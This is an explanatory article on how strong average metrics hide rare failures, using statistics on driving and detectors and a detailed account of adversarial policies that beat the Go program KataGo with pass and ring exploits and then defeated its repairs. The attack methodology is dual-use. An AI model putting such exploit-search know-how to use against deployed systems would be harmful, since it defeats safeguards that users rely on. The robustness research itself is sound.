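# Hidden failures in deployed AI systems with strong average performance

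## What is a latent failure, and how can a good average hide it?

A latent failure is a flaw in a deployed system that its usual performance figures do not reveal. Game-playing programs, medical imaging software, driving automation, fraud detectors and public language models can all have such flaws while earning excellent overall scores. People usually judge these systems by a headline metric, a single figure such as win rate, accuracy or crashes per million miles. This figure can be correct even when the flaw is serious, because failures in a small share of cases barely change the average.

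Some flaws of this kind appear only on certain inputs or for certain people. Others stay hidden until someone runs an adversarial search, in which people or a trained program deliberately look for inputs that make the system fail. Ordinary unreliability, by contrast, is visible in the average. If a forecast misses one day in ten, with no pattern to the misses, anyone who reads its 10% error rate knows how likely it is to be wrong on a given day.

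### Where the term comes from

The term "latent failure" comes from the study of industrial accidents. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) distinguished active failures, which are errors by pilots or control-room staff that do immediate harm, from latent failures, which are earlier decisions whose damage lies dormant until a local event triggers it. Operators had initiated only about 8% of the 387 root causes behind significant events at nuclear plants. Reason compared latent failures to pathogens in the body, but conceded that the comparison would be of little use if people could identify the pathogens only after an accident. The vocabulary has since spread to medicine. *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, a glossary entry from AHRQ, the US health-care quality agency, gives the example of a hospital that stocks several types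 of infusion pump, which makes programming mistakes more likely.

Reason was thinking of managers and designers. The idea is narrower for software, and in one respect simpler, because software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli wrote in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that the faults are there from the start, and that the stream of inputs from outside determines when they produce an error.

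### The headline metrics

A win rate is the share of games a program wins against a particular set of opponents. Accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right. Both depend heavily on which opponents or cases are counted.

Describing a detector's performance takes more than one number. Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a tumour. It flags 90 of those 100 and 45 of the 900 healthy scans. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged, is 855 out of 900, or 95%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, is 90 out of 135, or 67%. Its accuracy is 94.5%. All four numbers come from the same 1,000 scans, and a vendor can truthfully report only the one that looks best.

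Many detectors produce a score instead of a yes or no, and leave the user to choose the cut-off. Their performance is usually reported as the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the system scores a random true case above a random non-case. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC is an average over all such pairs, so a high value can hide consistent failure on a small group of cases. Suppose a system ranks 99% of patients with a disease above every patient without it, and the remaining 1% below every patient without it. Its AUC is 0.99, even though it does worse than chance on that 1%.

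The headline figure for vehicles is a rate per mile, which depends heavily on what counts as an event. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gives the American figures for 2013 as 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. An estimate that includes unreported crashes raises the crash figure to 382, which about doubles the human crash rate that an automated car has to beat.

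### The arithmetic of the average

Divide the cases that a system meets into subgroups, sets of cases that share a feature. Write w_g for the share of all cases that fall in subgroup g and e_g for the error rate within it. The overall error rate is the weighted sum

E = Σ w_g × e_g

where the weights add up to 1. Now take a system that gets 2% of ordinary cases wrong and has one bad subgroup, which makes up 0.1% of cases and on which it fails 95% of the time. The bad subgroup contributes 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00095, or about 0.1 percentage points. The overall error rate is 2.09%. If the subgroup had been as easy as everything else, it would have been 2.00%.

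A test can easily miss this. A random sample of 1,000 cases contains one case from the bad subgroup on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. A sample of 10,000 contains about ten, which add nine or so errors to an expected 200. But the error count in a sample that size typically varies by about 14 in either direction by chance, so the extra nine can't be distinguished from random variation. Evaluators would see the problem immediately if they sorted the errors by subgroup, but they would first have to think of checking that subgroup.

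The weights depend on where the system is used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that the "reliability of a product" is a loose phrase, since the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. They also warn that engineers had no method for carrying a reliability estimate from one environment to another. Moving a system to a new hospital or city can change the weights w_g, and therefore E, even if every e_g stays the same.

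An opponent can deliberately change the weights. The 0.1% in the example is how often bad cases turn up when nobody is trying to produce them. Someone who knows what the bad cases look like and can submit them at will raises that weight to 1. E then equals e_g, so the error rate rises from 2% to 95% with no change to the system's code. An opponent who submits a bad case on only half of all attempts still raises the error rate to 48.5%. This is roughly what happened when amateurs beat Go programs stronger than any professional. Wherever an opponent can choose the inputs, the highest e_g they can reach is what matters, and E is nearly irrelevant.

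Something similar can happen without an opponent. A person may belong to a subgroup for life because of their anatomy, an accent or a chronic illness, and for that person the subgroup's weight is always 1. E still measures the total number of errors across the population fairly well, which a health service can reasonably care about, but it does not show how often this patient should expect errors.

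How soon a flaw is discovered depends on how often the system meets the situation that triggers it. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Such a fault is unlikely ever to appear on a single machine, but across 5,000 machines running around the clock it appears about once a year. Testing also removes the frequent faults first, because they appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold while the accumulated testing time grew almost twelvefold. The faults that survive long testing are therefore mostly rare, and a good average does very little to rule them out.

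### What a clean record proves

Some systems have no recorded failures of the kind that matters most. Statisticians can still bound the probability of such a failure with the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. To derive this, let p be the true failure probability, so that n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 2.996/n.

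In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no deaths or no complications in the early years of keyhole surgery. They credit the formula to Hanley and advise using it when n is above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster can be 95% confident only that the disaster rate is no higher than 3%.

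Under the rule of three, a fleet operator needs about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) to show with 95% confidence that its cars kill no more often than human drivers, whose rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock reach the same figure from the exact formula, and add that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 with no deaths. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 230 deaths per 100 million miles for that record, around 200 times the human rate, so the record could not show whether the cars were very safe or far more dangerous than human drivers.

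A real fleet will have some failures, and it then takes more miles to estimate the failure rate precisely or to test whether it is lower than the human rate. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's estimates against the three human benchmarks. "Power" is the chance that the comparison detects a real improvement.

| What the miles must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
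|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures, at 95% confidence | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20%, at 95% confidence | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the benchmark, at 95% confidence and 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

With the test in the last row, showing a 5% improvement in the death rate would require 215 billion miles. The required mileage doesn't depend on the number of cars, but the RAND report's figures in years assume a fleet of 100. A fleet of 10,000 would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks.

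*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering society SAE, objects that the estimates of billions of miles from RAND and two car-industry firms rely on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposes a method from epidemiology for records of zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection has some force for a fleet much safer than human drivers, because such a fleet would have very few deaths to count. It applies less to the figures in the table. The 275 million miles come from the binomial distribution, and the 8.8 billion correspond to 96 expected deaths, well above the 30 that Kalra and Paddock set as the minimum for the Gaussian approximation.

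The more serious limitation is that all of this concerns the average mile. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a short reply on an engineers' mailing list, Thomas (2016) pointed out that test miles count only if the cars meet the same conditions, with the same frequency, as the human drivers in the comparison. Even when they do, the bound for a subgroup is much weaker than the bound for the whole. If a subgroup makes up a share w_g of the trials, then n trials without a failure contain only n × w_g from that subgroup, and the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/(n × w_g). For example, a car that meets a certain awkward situation once in 100,000 miles will have met it 13 times in 1.3 million miles. Even if the car handled it correctly all 13 times, its failure rate in that situation could still be as high as about 20%, and an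 operator who saw only the mileage would have no reason to suspect it.

Engineers had reached similar limits with aircraft decades earlier. Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose probability of failure over a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. Such a system has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours, so a tester running one unit should expect to wait 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 units, the expected wait is still 114 years. Fixing faults as they appear doesn't make this kind of testing practical either. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time, and found that the last bug in one program would take an expected 340,000 years to appear.

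They did find one exception. A system that receives one input a month in use, but can be tested on an input in a tenth of a second, needs only about 16 days of testing to reach the same standard. Flight computers are nothing like this, but software that reads one scan at a time is somewhat closer, since a hospital can quickly rerun years of stored scans. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on*, observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt is now often whether the test equipment can be trusted, including whatever judges if an answer is right. They also deny ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence can be collected about it.

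The argument also has a Bayesian version, in which an observer updates a prior belief based on a record of success. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for time t₀ without failure has a t₀/(t + t₀) chance of surviving a further time t. After 1,000 hours without failure, this observer would give the system a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, and a 95% chance of surviving only about another 53.

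Everyone starts with some prior opinion, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticises the routine use of 95% upper bounds for ignoring this. An analyst who uses such a bound in a later decision, meaning to be cautious, can make a worse decision than one who openly states all the available knowledge. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post whose author had reworked the RAND problem along Bayesian lines, similarly argues that counting miles as if nothing else were known is unrealistic, because no company puts a car on the road without a great deal of prior engineering. But the post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after the driving depends heavily on confidence before it. The main question therefore seems to be whether the prior confidence is sound. If it is, a modest clean record is enough, but if it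 is not, such a record will not expose the mistake. There is reason to doubt the priors, too, since Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, starts from the premise that the expensive analyses behind claims of extremely improbable accidents are often wrong.

### When most alarms are false

Rarity also makes a detector's positive results less reliable, to a degree that surprises even people who know the formula. A well-known example comes from Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and Beznosov's course slides, *Intrusion Detection* (2012), reproduce the calculation. In the example, a test has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

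If a million people are tested for a disease that affects one in 10,000, 100 of them are ill, and the test flags 99 of those. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, which is 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 people who test positive are ill, so the positive predictive value is just under 1%. If one person in 100 had the disease, the same test would be right in half its alarms, and if half the population had it, in 99% of them. Accuracy doesn't reveal this difference because it is 99% in all three cases. A test that never flagged anyone would be 99.99% accurate for the one-in-10,000 disease.

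Axelsson studied software that watches a computer network for intruders. His example assumes a million log records a day and two intrusions that leave ten records each, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an attack. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson expected that a security officer would by then have stopped checking the alarms, in which case the detector would protect nobody despite its sensitivity. The flaw comes from using this detector where attacks are so rare, so a laboratory test on equal numbers of attack and harmless records would not reveal it.

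A test can give no false positives in 13,000 trials and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. *The First Positive* considers a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test gives no false positives in 13,000 trials, its positive predictive value looks like 100%. If the true rate is one false positive in 13,000, the value is 4.9%. The rule of three allows a rate of up to three in 13,000, which lowers the value to 1.7%.

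### Four ways for a figure to hide a flaw

The most obvious explanation is that the subgroup is rare. The weighted average fully describes this case, because the subgroup's weight w_g is so small that even a very high error rate e_g barely changes the average. More data helps, and so does deliberately collecting cases from the suspect subgroup.

More data does not help when the test data share a shortcut with the training data. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but isn't what the system is meant to detect. For example, a program for grading apples might be trained on pictures by a photographer who always put the bruised apples on a blue tray. The program learns to look for blue, and it passes its test because the same photographer took the test pictures. Ten times as many pictures from the same studio would only make people more confident in the wrong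 number. In the formula, the measured e_g is low, but the e_g in the packing shed is high. Only pictures from somewhere else would reveal the difference.

A metric can also leave out the harm altogether. If a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus while children are crossing and hits nobody, it adds miles without adding a crash, so the dangerous act very slightly improves its score on crashes per million miles. Even plentiful data from realistic test conditions won't show this failure unless someone decides to count it.

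The remaining possibility is that nobody learns the true outcome. Suppose taxpayers file 1,000 false returns, a tax office's program flags 600 of them, informers expose another 100, and the other 300 are never discovered. The office divides 600 by the 700 false returns it knows about and records a sensitivity of 86%, when the true figure is 60%. False alarms can be just as hard to detect, since a lender that turns down a good applicant will not find out that the loan would have been repaid. In milder cases people do learn the outcome, but late. The time between a system's decision and learning whether it was right is called the label delay, and during that time any accuracy figure covers only earlier decisions.

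These can occur together. For example, nobody may follow up the outcomes of a rare subgroup, and a shortcut may fail only on rare cases. Separating them still matters because money spent on the wrong remedy, usually a larger test set of the same kind, produces a more precise figure without fixing the flaw.

### Dating a failure

To compare how long different flaws stayed hidden, one needs the same dates for each. Five are useful:

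- Entry into use: the day the flawed version began to serve real users. A flaw that arrived with an update dates from the update, even if the product is much older.
- First known occurrence: the earliest event that anyone can now attribute to the flaw. Investigators often find it in old records, long after the flaw is famous.
- First notice by an insider: the earliest sign that someone at the developer or operator knew.
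- Public evidence: the first sound demonstration open to outsiders, such as a paper, an official investigation or a reproducible attack.
- Verified repair: the day someone showed that the fix works, which may be much later than the day the developer announced it.

Discovery time is the time from when a flaw enters use to the first sound public evidence of it. If an insider noticed the flaw early and kept quiet, a long discovery time reflects poor disclosure rather than poor detection, so the report should separately give the date the insider noticed, whenever the record contains it. This date will often be missing.

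The repair date is the hardest to establish. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, that most reliability models of their time assumed it would not, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure that the fix caused. The time needed depends on whether the tests target the bad subgroup. By the rule of three, 60 trials on that subgroup without a failure bring the upper bound on its failure rate down from 95% to 5%. A tester who can produce such cases on demand may finish in a day, but one who waits for them in ordinary use, where they make up one case in 1,000, needs about 60,000 cases. If an opponent has moved on to a slightly different trick, even those 60,000 cases provide very little evidence that the repair works.

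## How did weak players beat game programs stronger than any professional?

In late 2022 researchers trained a Go program that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in more than 97% of games. Amateurs could easily beat the new program. It won against KataGo by repeatedly steering games into a kind of position that KataGo misjudged, and people soon learned to do the same without computer help. KataGo's developer had noticed the misjudgement a year or two earlier, but nobody had yet shown that an opponent could cause it at will.

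### Go, and how KataGo learned it

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group and removes it from the board by filling its last liberty. An eye is an empty point or small area that a group surrounds. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. A surrounded group without two eyes usually dies unless it captures one of its neighbours first, so the number of liberties each group has decides many fights. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

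David Wu, a programmer and experienced amateur player, published KataGo in 2019. He explains how it works in an edited interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes a board position and outputs a set of plausible next moves and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. A search procedure then plays out the promising moves, runs the network on the resulting positions, and revises the first estimates. The network plays better with search than without it, so KataGo plays huge numbers of games against itself using search, and training adjusts the network to predict the stronger moves that the search found. The cycle then repeats. Search is usually measured in "visits" per move, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it plays.

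KataGo plays far above human level by any ordinary standard. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that its strongest 2022 network played like one of Europe's top 100 players with no search, and much better than the best humans with 4,096 search visits per move. Training that network took the equivalent of over 15,000 days of work by one V100, a data-centre GPU. An early version of KataGo had already beaten ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

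The main measure of KataGo's strength is a rating calculated from wins and losses. The ratings on KataGo's training site are based on almost two million games between KataGo networks, which may inflate the figures slightly, according to the site. The site mixes many different networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but all of them learned the game in much the same way, and none was designed to find KataGo's weaknesses.

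There were decent reasons to think this didn't matter. A program that plays itself always faces an opponent able to punish the mistakes it knows about, and idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues also cite an argument by Czarnecki and others that real games such as Go become more transitive as skill rises, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then among very strong players A should nearly always beat C. If these arguments held for KataGo, no weak player should be able to win most games against it.

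### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues used adversarial search to look for such a player. They froze one KataGo network, the victim, and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. Like any other player, the adversary could only place stones or pass. It could also run the victim's network on any position, but it could not read the network's weights. KataGo is free to download, so anyone can run its network this way.

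The adversary's training resembled KataGo's own, with two changes. First, it played against a frozen copy of the victim rather than itself, and it learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit the victim, not imitate it. Second, its search predicted the victim's replies with the victim's network, whereas a program's search normally models the opponent as playing the way the program does. One version of this method used less computation by treating the victim as playing straight from its network, with no search. An exact version simulated the victim's whole search, which multiplied the computation by the victim's number of visits.

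The adversary's network started from random values, partly to encourage it to explore. A random player loses almost every game against KataGo, so it gets almost no signal about what wins. Wang and colleagues therefore used a curriculum. KataGo's developers publish snapshots from throughout its training, so the adversary could start against an early, weak one and move to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Once it could beat the strongest network without search, the curriculum began giving the victim more search visits per move. KataGo-style training also helped because it includes side tasks, such as predicting which player will own each point at the end, which teach a program something even when it loses.

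Success in such a search has a precise meaning. Write u(π′, π) for the expected result of an opponent π′ against a strategy π, and v for the result that perfect play would give that opponent. The exploitability of π is then

max over π′ of u(π′, π) − v

Nobody can compute this maximum for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. But any adversary that wins gives a lower bound, since the best possible opponent must do at least as well. If a search finds no winning adversary, the maximum could still be high, because a better search might have found one.

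### The passing trick and the patch

Training the first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to stop playing too early. The adversary secured one corner and left some stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. Human players would usually agree that those stones were dead and remove them before counting. But KataGo had trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go, which leave such stones on the board and count empty space that touches both colours for neither side. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed in reply, and its corner scored more than KataGo's larger area.

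This attack alone would prove little, because it looks like a dispute over scoring and it hardly worked once KataGo used search. When KataGo searched with just 8 visits, the adversary won 15% of games using a version of its own search that used less compute, though it won 88% using the exact version.

Wang and colleagues then wrote a patch that stopped KataGo from passing while it still had a legal move outside territory that was safe even if its owner passed for the rest of the game. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly. Against the unpatched version, the patched one won 456 of 1,000 games when neither used search and 461 of 1,000 when each used 2,048 visits.

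After a patch blocked the easy trick, the researchers repeated the whole procedure against the patched victim. This took much longer, using 2,223 GPU-days, or about 14% of the victim's training compute. The new adversary won by a different method that did not depend on scoring conventions.

### The ring

The second adversary builds a small group and gets KataGo to surround it, so that KataGo's stones join up into a large ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but takes none of them. The ring runs out of liberties, the adversary captures dozens of stones, and KataGo loses the game.

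The table gives the results against KataGo with different amounts of search. The adversary itself always used 600 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | unpatched | 50 | 72% |

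The last two rows are based on 50 games each, so the true rate behind the 72% could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable, because 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo used less than a hundredth as many visits in its games against professionals. More search clearly helps KataGo, but no practical amount was enough to prevent these losses.

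For most of a losing game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Search improves on the network's estimates by looking ahead, but it still relies on the network to evaluate the position at the end of each line. If the network's estimates are wrong for every position along the way, the search probably won't detect the danger until it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

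Simple attempts would not have found this weakness. Wang and colleagues tried several fixed strategies they had written by hand, and none worked well against the patched program, though one that played along the edge won nearly half its games as White against the unpatched version. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a sparring partner and analysis tool for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, no one had exploited the weakness.

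Other researchers were attacking Go programs at the same time. Timbers and colleagues had developed a similar method and tried it on a private replica of AlphaZero, the program from Google's DeepMind on which KataGo's design is based. Their attacker won 90% of games against the replica without search and 65% against it with 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the replica with 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional, and possibly better than any human. This result, from a different codebase, supports the finding. Lan and colleagues found that KataGo with fewer than 50 visits played badly after they added two chosen moves to a position. Wang and colleagues object that this is unrealistic, since an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win.

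### Good against KataGo, bad at Go

Wang and colleagues put the adversary on KGS, a public Go server, for a month, and even novices beat it. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This is the best evidence that the attack exploits a specific flaw in KataGo. If the researchers had merely found a quicker way to train a strong Go player, that player would have beaten amateurs too.

Large rings of stones form very rarely when both sides simply try to play well, so they hardly affect KataGo's rating, but the adversary creates one in nearly every game.

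Wang and colleagues tried the adversary, without further training, on two other programs stronger than any human. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A player who loses to novices should win almost no games against such programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted replies as if the opponent were KataGo.

People could adapt better. Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS that was unconnected to the researchers. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits a move. He won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Others then used the same idea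 against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

A match in July 2026 gives some sense of how large that advantage is. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap and beat KataGo two games to one. Most people in the Go world had expected him to lose, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. He won the last game by avoiding fights and securing territory. An amateur who knew about the ring could beat KataGo after giving it nine stones, while Shin needed two stones from KataGo to win narrowly.

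The human wins also matter for security because they show that someone can develop an attack on software they can inspect and then use it against software they can't. Pelrine didn't need KataGo's weights or outputs once he understood the idea, and FineArt is a closed program that the researchers never attacked directly.

### Why the network misjudges a ring

In *Ars Technica article about go*, a forum discussion of press coverage of the attack, Wu, posting as lightvector, guesses that the network learns to judge a group by something like a walk along its stones. The walk starts at any stone, goes in every direction, and adds up liberties and eyes until it reaches the ends of the group. If the total is high enough, the network rates the group as safe.

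On a ring, the walk never reaches an end, so it counts the same liberties again on each lap. Suppose a ring has eight liberties and the group enclosing it has twelve. The ring will lose that race, but after two laps the count is sixteen, and the ring appears to be winning.

Wu estimates that such a method works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Even where it should fail, the ring often has enough liberties anyway. Self-play therefore puts very little pressure on the network to learn a harder method that handles loops. Small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble.

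Wu gives a related example in the interview with Go Magic. As a rule of thumb, players judge whether an eye is real or false by how many of the four diagonal points around it the opponent holds. The rule fails for the two-headed dragon, a looping group whose two eyes both look false but still keep it alive. That shape confuses people too, but they usually understand it after one explanation.

This explanation is a hypothesis. Wu calls his account an oversimplification, says that different networks may learn different wrong methods, and has said he is a little over 70% confident in the general picture. Nobody has identified the counting procedure inside a network. The most direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a broken ring. The activity was similar through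 the 25th layer, but a few channels differed sharply in the 26th, and later training on ring positions changed those same channels. This shows that the network processes closed and broken rings differently, and roughly where, but not that it counts liberties twice.

The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them. The second is that the type of network matters. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points, with some extra components that pool information across the board. A network built from local steps might naturally learn a local walk. Later experiments did not support the strong form of this second part.

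### Who knew, and when

Wu says in the same forum post that he tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero "a couple years ago" and found that they had great trouble with rings. He was writing around the end of 2022, when he had just begun an experiment in training KataGo on such positions, so his tests probably date from 2020 or 2021. He thought the researchers' adversary was new only because it was the first automated program to aim for these positions.

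Wu already knew that Go programs often misjudged rings. Programs had other known blind spots, such as ladders, which are long zigzag chases across the board, but they rarely lost normal games because of them. A developer could therefore reasonably treat the ring flaw as a curiosity. The most important finding of the 2022 attack was that an opponent could force the situation nearly every time and win, even against very deep search.

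KataGo was released in 2019, an insider first noticed the weakness in 2020 or 2021, and public proof came in late 2022, so discovery took about three years. The starting date is somewhat uncertain because the exact weakness changed as KataGo improved. An adversary trained to beat the strongest network also did well against a snapshot from about a quarter of the way through training, but poorly against a much earlier one.

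### The repairs

Wu quickly began training KataGo against the ring attack. From mid-December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions in which the attack had already begun. The original adversary did steadily worse against the new networks, and it won none of 50 games against one from May 2023, when KataGo used only 32 visits. Someone who tested the repair with only the original attack would have concluded that the problem was solved.

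Wang and colleagues trained the adversary against the repaired networks for another 1,155 GPU-days, about half the compute used for the first ring attack. It then won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still won with rings, but in a slightly different way.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tested three kinds of repair. The researchers trained new attackers against each repaired program. They checked whether the program still made losing blunders that a human would avoid, how much compute a new attack needed, and whether more search during play overcame the weakness. The table shows the results.

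| Repair | New attack | KataGo-style victim's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen positions, up to December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| Chosen positions, up to December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Chosen positions, up to May 2024 | larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring with a very small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | "atari" ring | 512 | 81% |
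| Vision transformer | ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

One defence continued Wu's own approach of training the program on chosen positions. As online players found new kinds of ring, Wu added them to the training set, and the share of games starting from such positions rose to a few tenths of a percent. The repaired program never lost to the original adversary. Further training against the repaired program then raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence had. The adversary won less often when the program searched heavily. In February 2024 Wu added positions from two of the researchers' newer attacks, but the May 2024 network still lost more than half its games to the next attack.

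The gift attack was a new kind of attack that exploited the "superko" rule. This rule, used in many versions of Go, forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position, so that games can't repeat forever. The attacker sets up a shape in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could capture one back. Superko makes the recapture illegal, and a group of the attacker's stones that had looked dead survives. KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network even received an input marking the moves the rule forbade. The attack took 6% as much compute as training KataGo, and it worked poorly against deep search.

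Tseng and colleagues then trained KataGo and its adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo on a mix of games, 18% against the latest adversary and the rest ordinary self-play, and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries. But the final adversary, using 26% as much compute, beat the final version of KataGo 90% of the time, and it still won 42% of games when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits.

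They also trained an attacker that had never seen the intermediate versions, as an outsider would. It started from an early adversary that did not use rings, but it still learned to use them. The attacker gets KataGo to build several bamboo joints, which are pairs of stones facing each other across a gap, and these gradually link up into a long ring. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's site, notes that bamboo joints are normally efficient shapes with strong connections. The attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the victim's compute, but only 4% at 4,096 visits, and further training did not help. This repair did make KataGo harder to beat at 4,096 visits, where the unrepaired version had lost 97% of its games.

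This experiment also shows that an adversarial search can mislead the people who run it. In three of the middle rounds the adversary did badly, and KataGo looked much safer. But the final adversary beat those versions of KataGo too, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. If they had stopped after one of those rounds, they would have had good test results for a program that was no more robust than the final one.

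The third repair used a vision transformer to test whether convolutional networks caused the weakness. A vision transformer can relate any two parts of the board directly, without passing information from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. It was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search, but they estimate that it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. It lost 78% of its games to a retrained ring attack. It also lost 2.5% to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, and it misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11. The local design of convolutional networks therefore can't be the whole cause. Self-play is the most obvious remaining explanation, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

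Architecture may still matter somewhat. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju and colleagues alternated convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They took 24 openings from Wang and colleagues' games, each already containing a ring, and played each one 30 times against the original adversary. The adversary succeeded 70% of the time against a plain convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. However, both networks had learned from a million human games instead of self-play. Nobody trained a new attacker against the mixed network, and KataGo's first repair had also done very well against the original adversary.

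### What the variants show

Wu, who discussed these results with the researchers, thinks the particular ring an attacker finds means very little. Rings can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, with or without a big eye, and in a race with the group inside, the groups outside, or both. The combinations are practically endless, and an attacker that finds one that works has no reason to look for others, so which one it finds is largely accidental. Wu therefore disagreed with treating each new ring as a separate discovery and concluding that changing the type of network or adding more rounds leads to new kinds of failure.

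On this reading, the programs have one broad weakness that takes a vast number of forms. Self-play covers ordinary liberty races fairly well, but what the network learns from them doesn't carry over to rings, and what it learns from one ring helps too little with the next. Consistent with this, Tseng and colleagues found that the variants were about equally difficult for humans, but that a network that had mastered several could fail completely on another.

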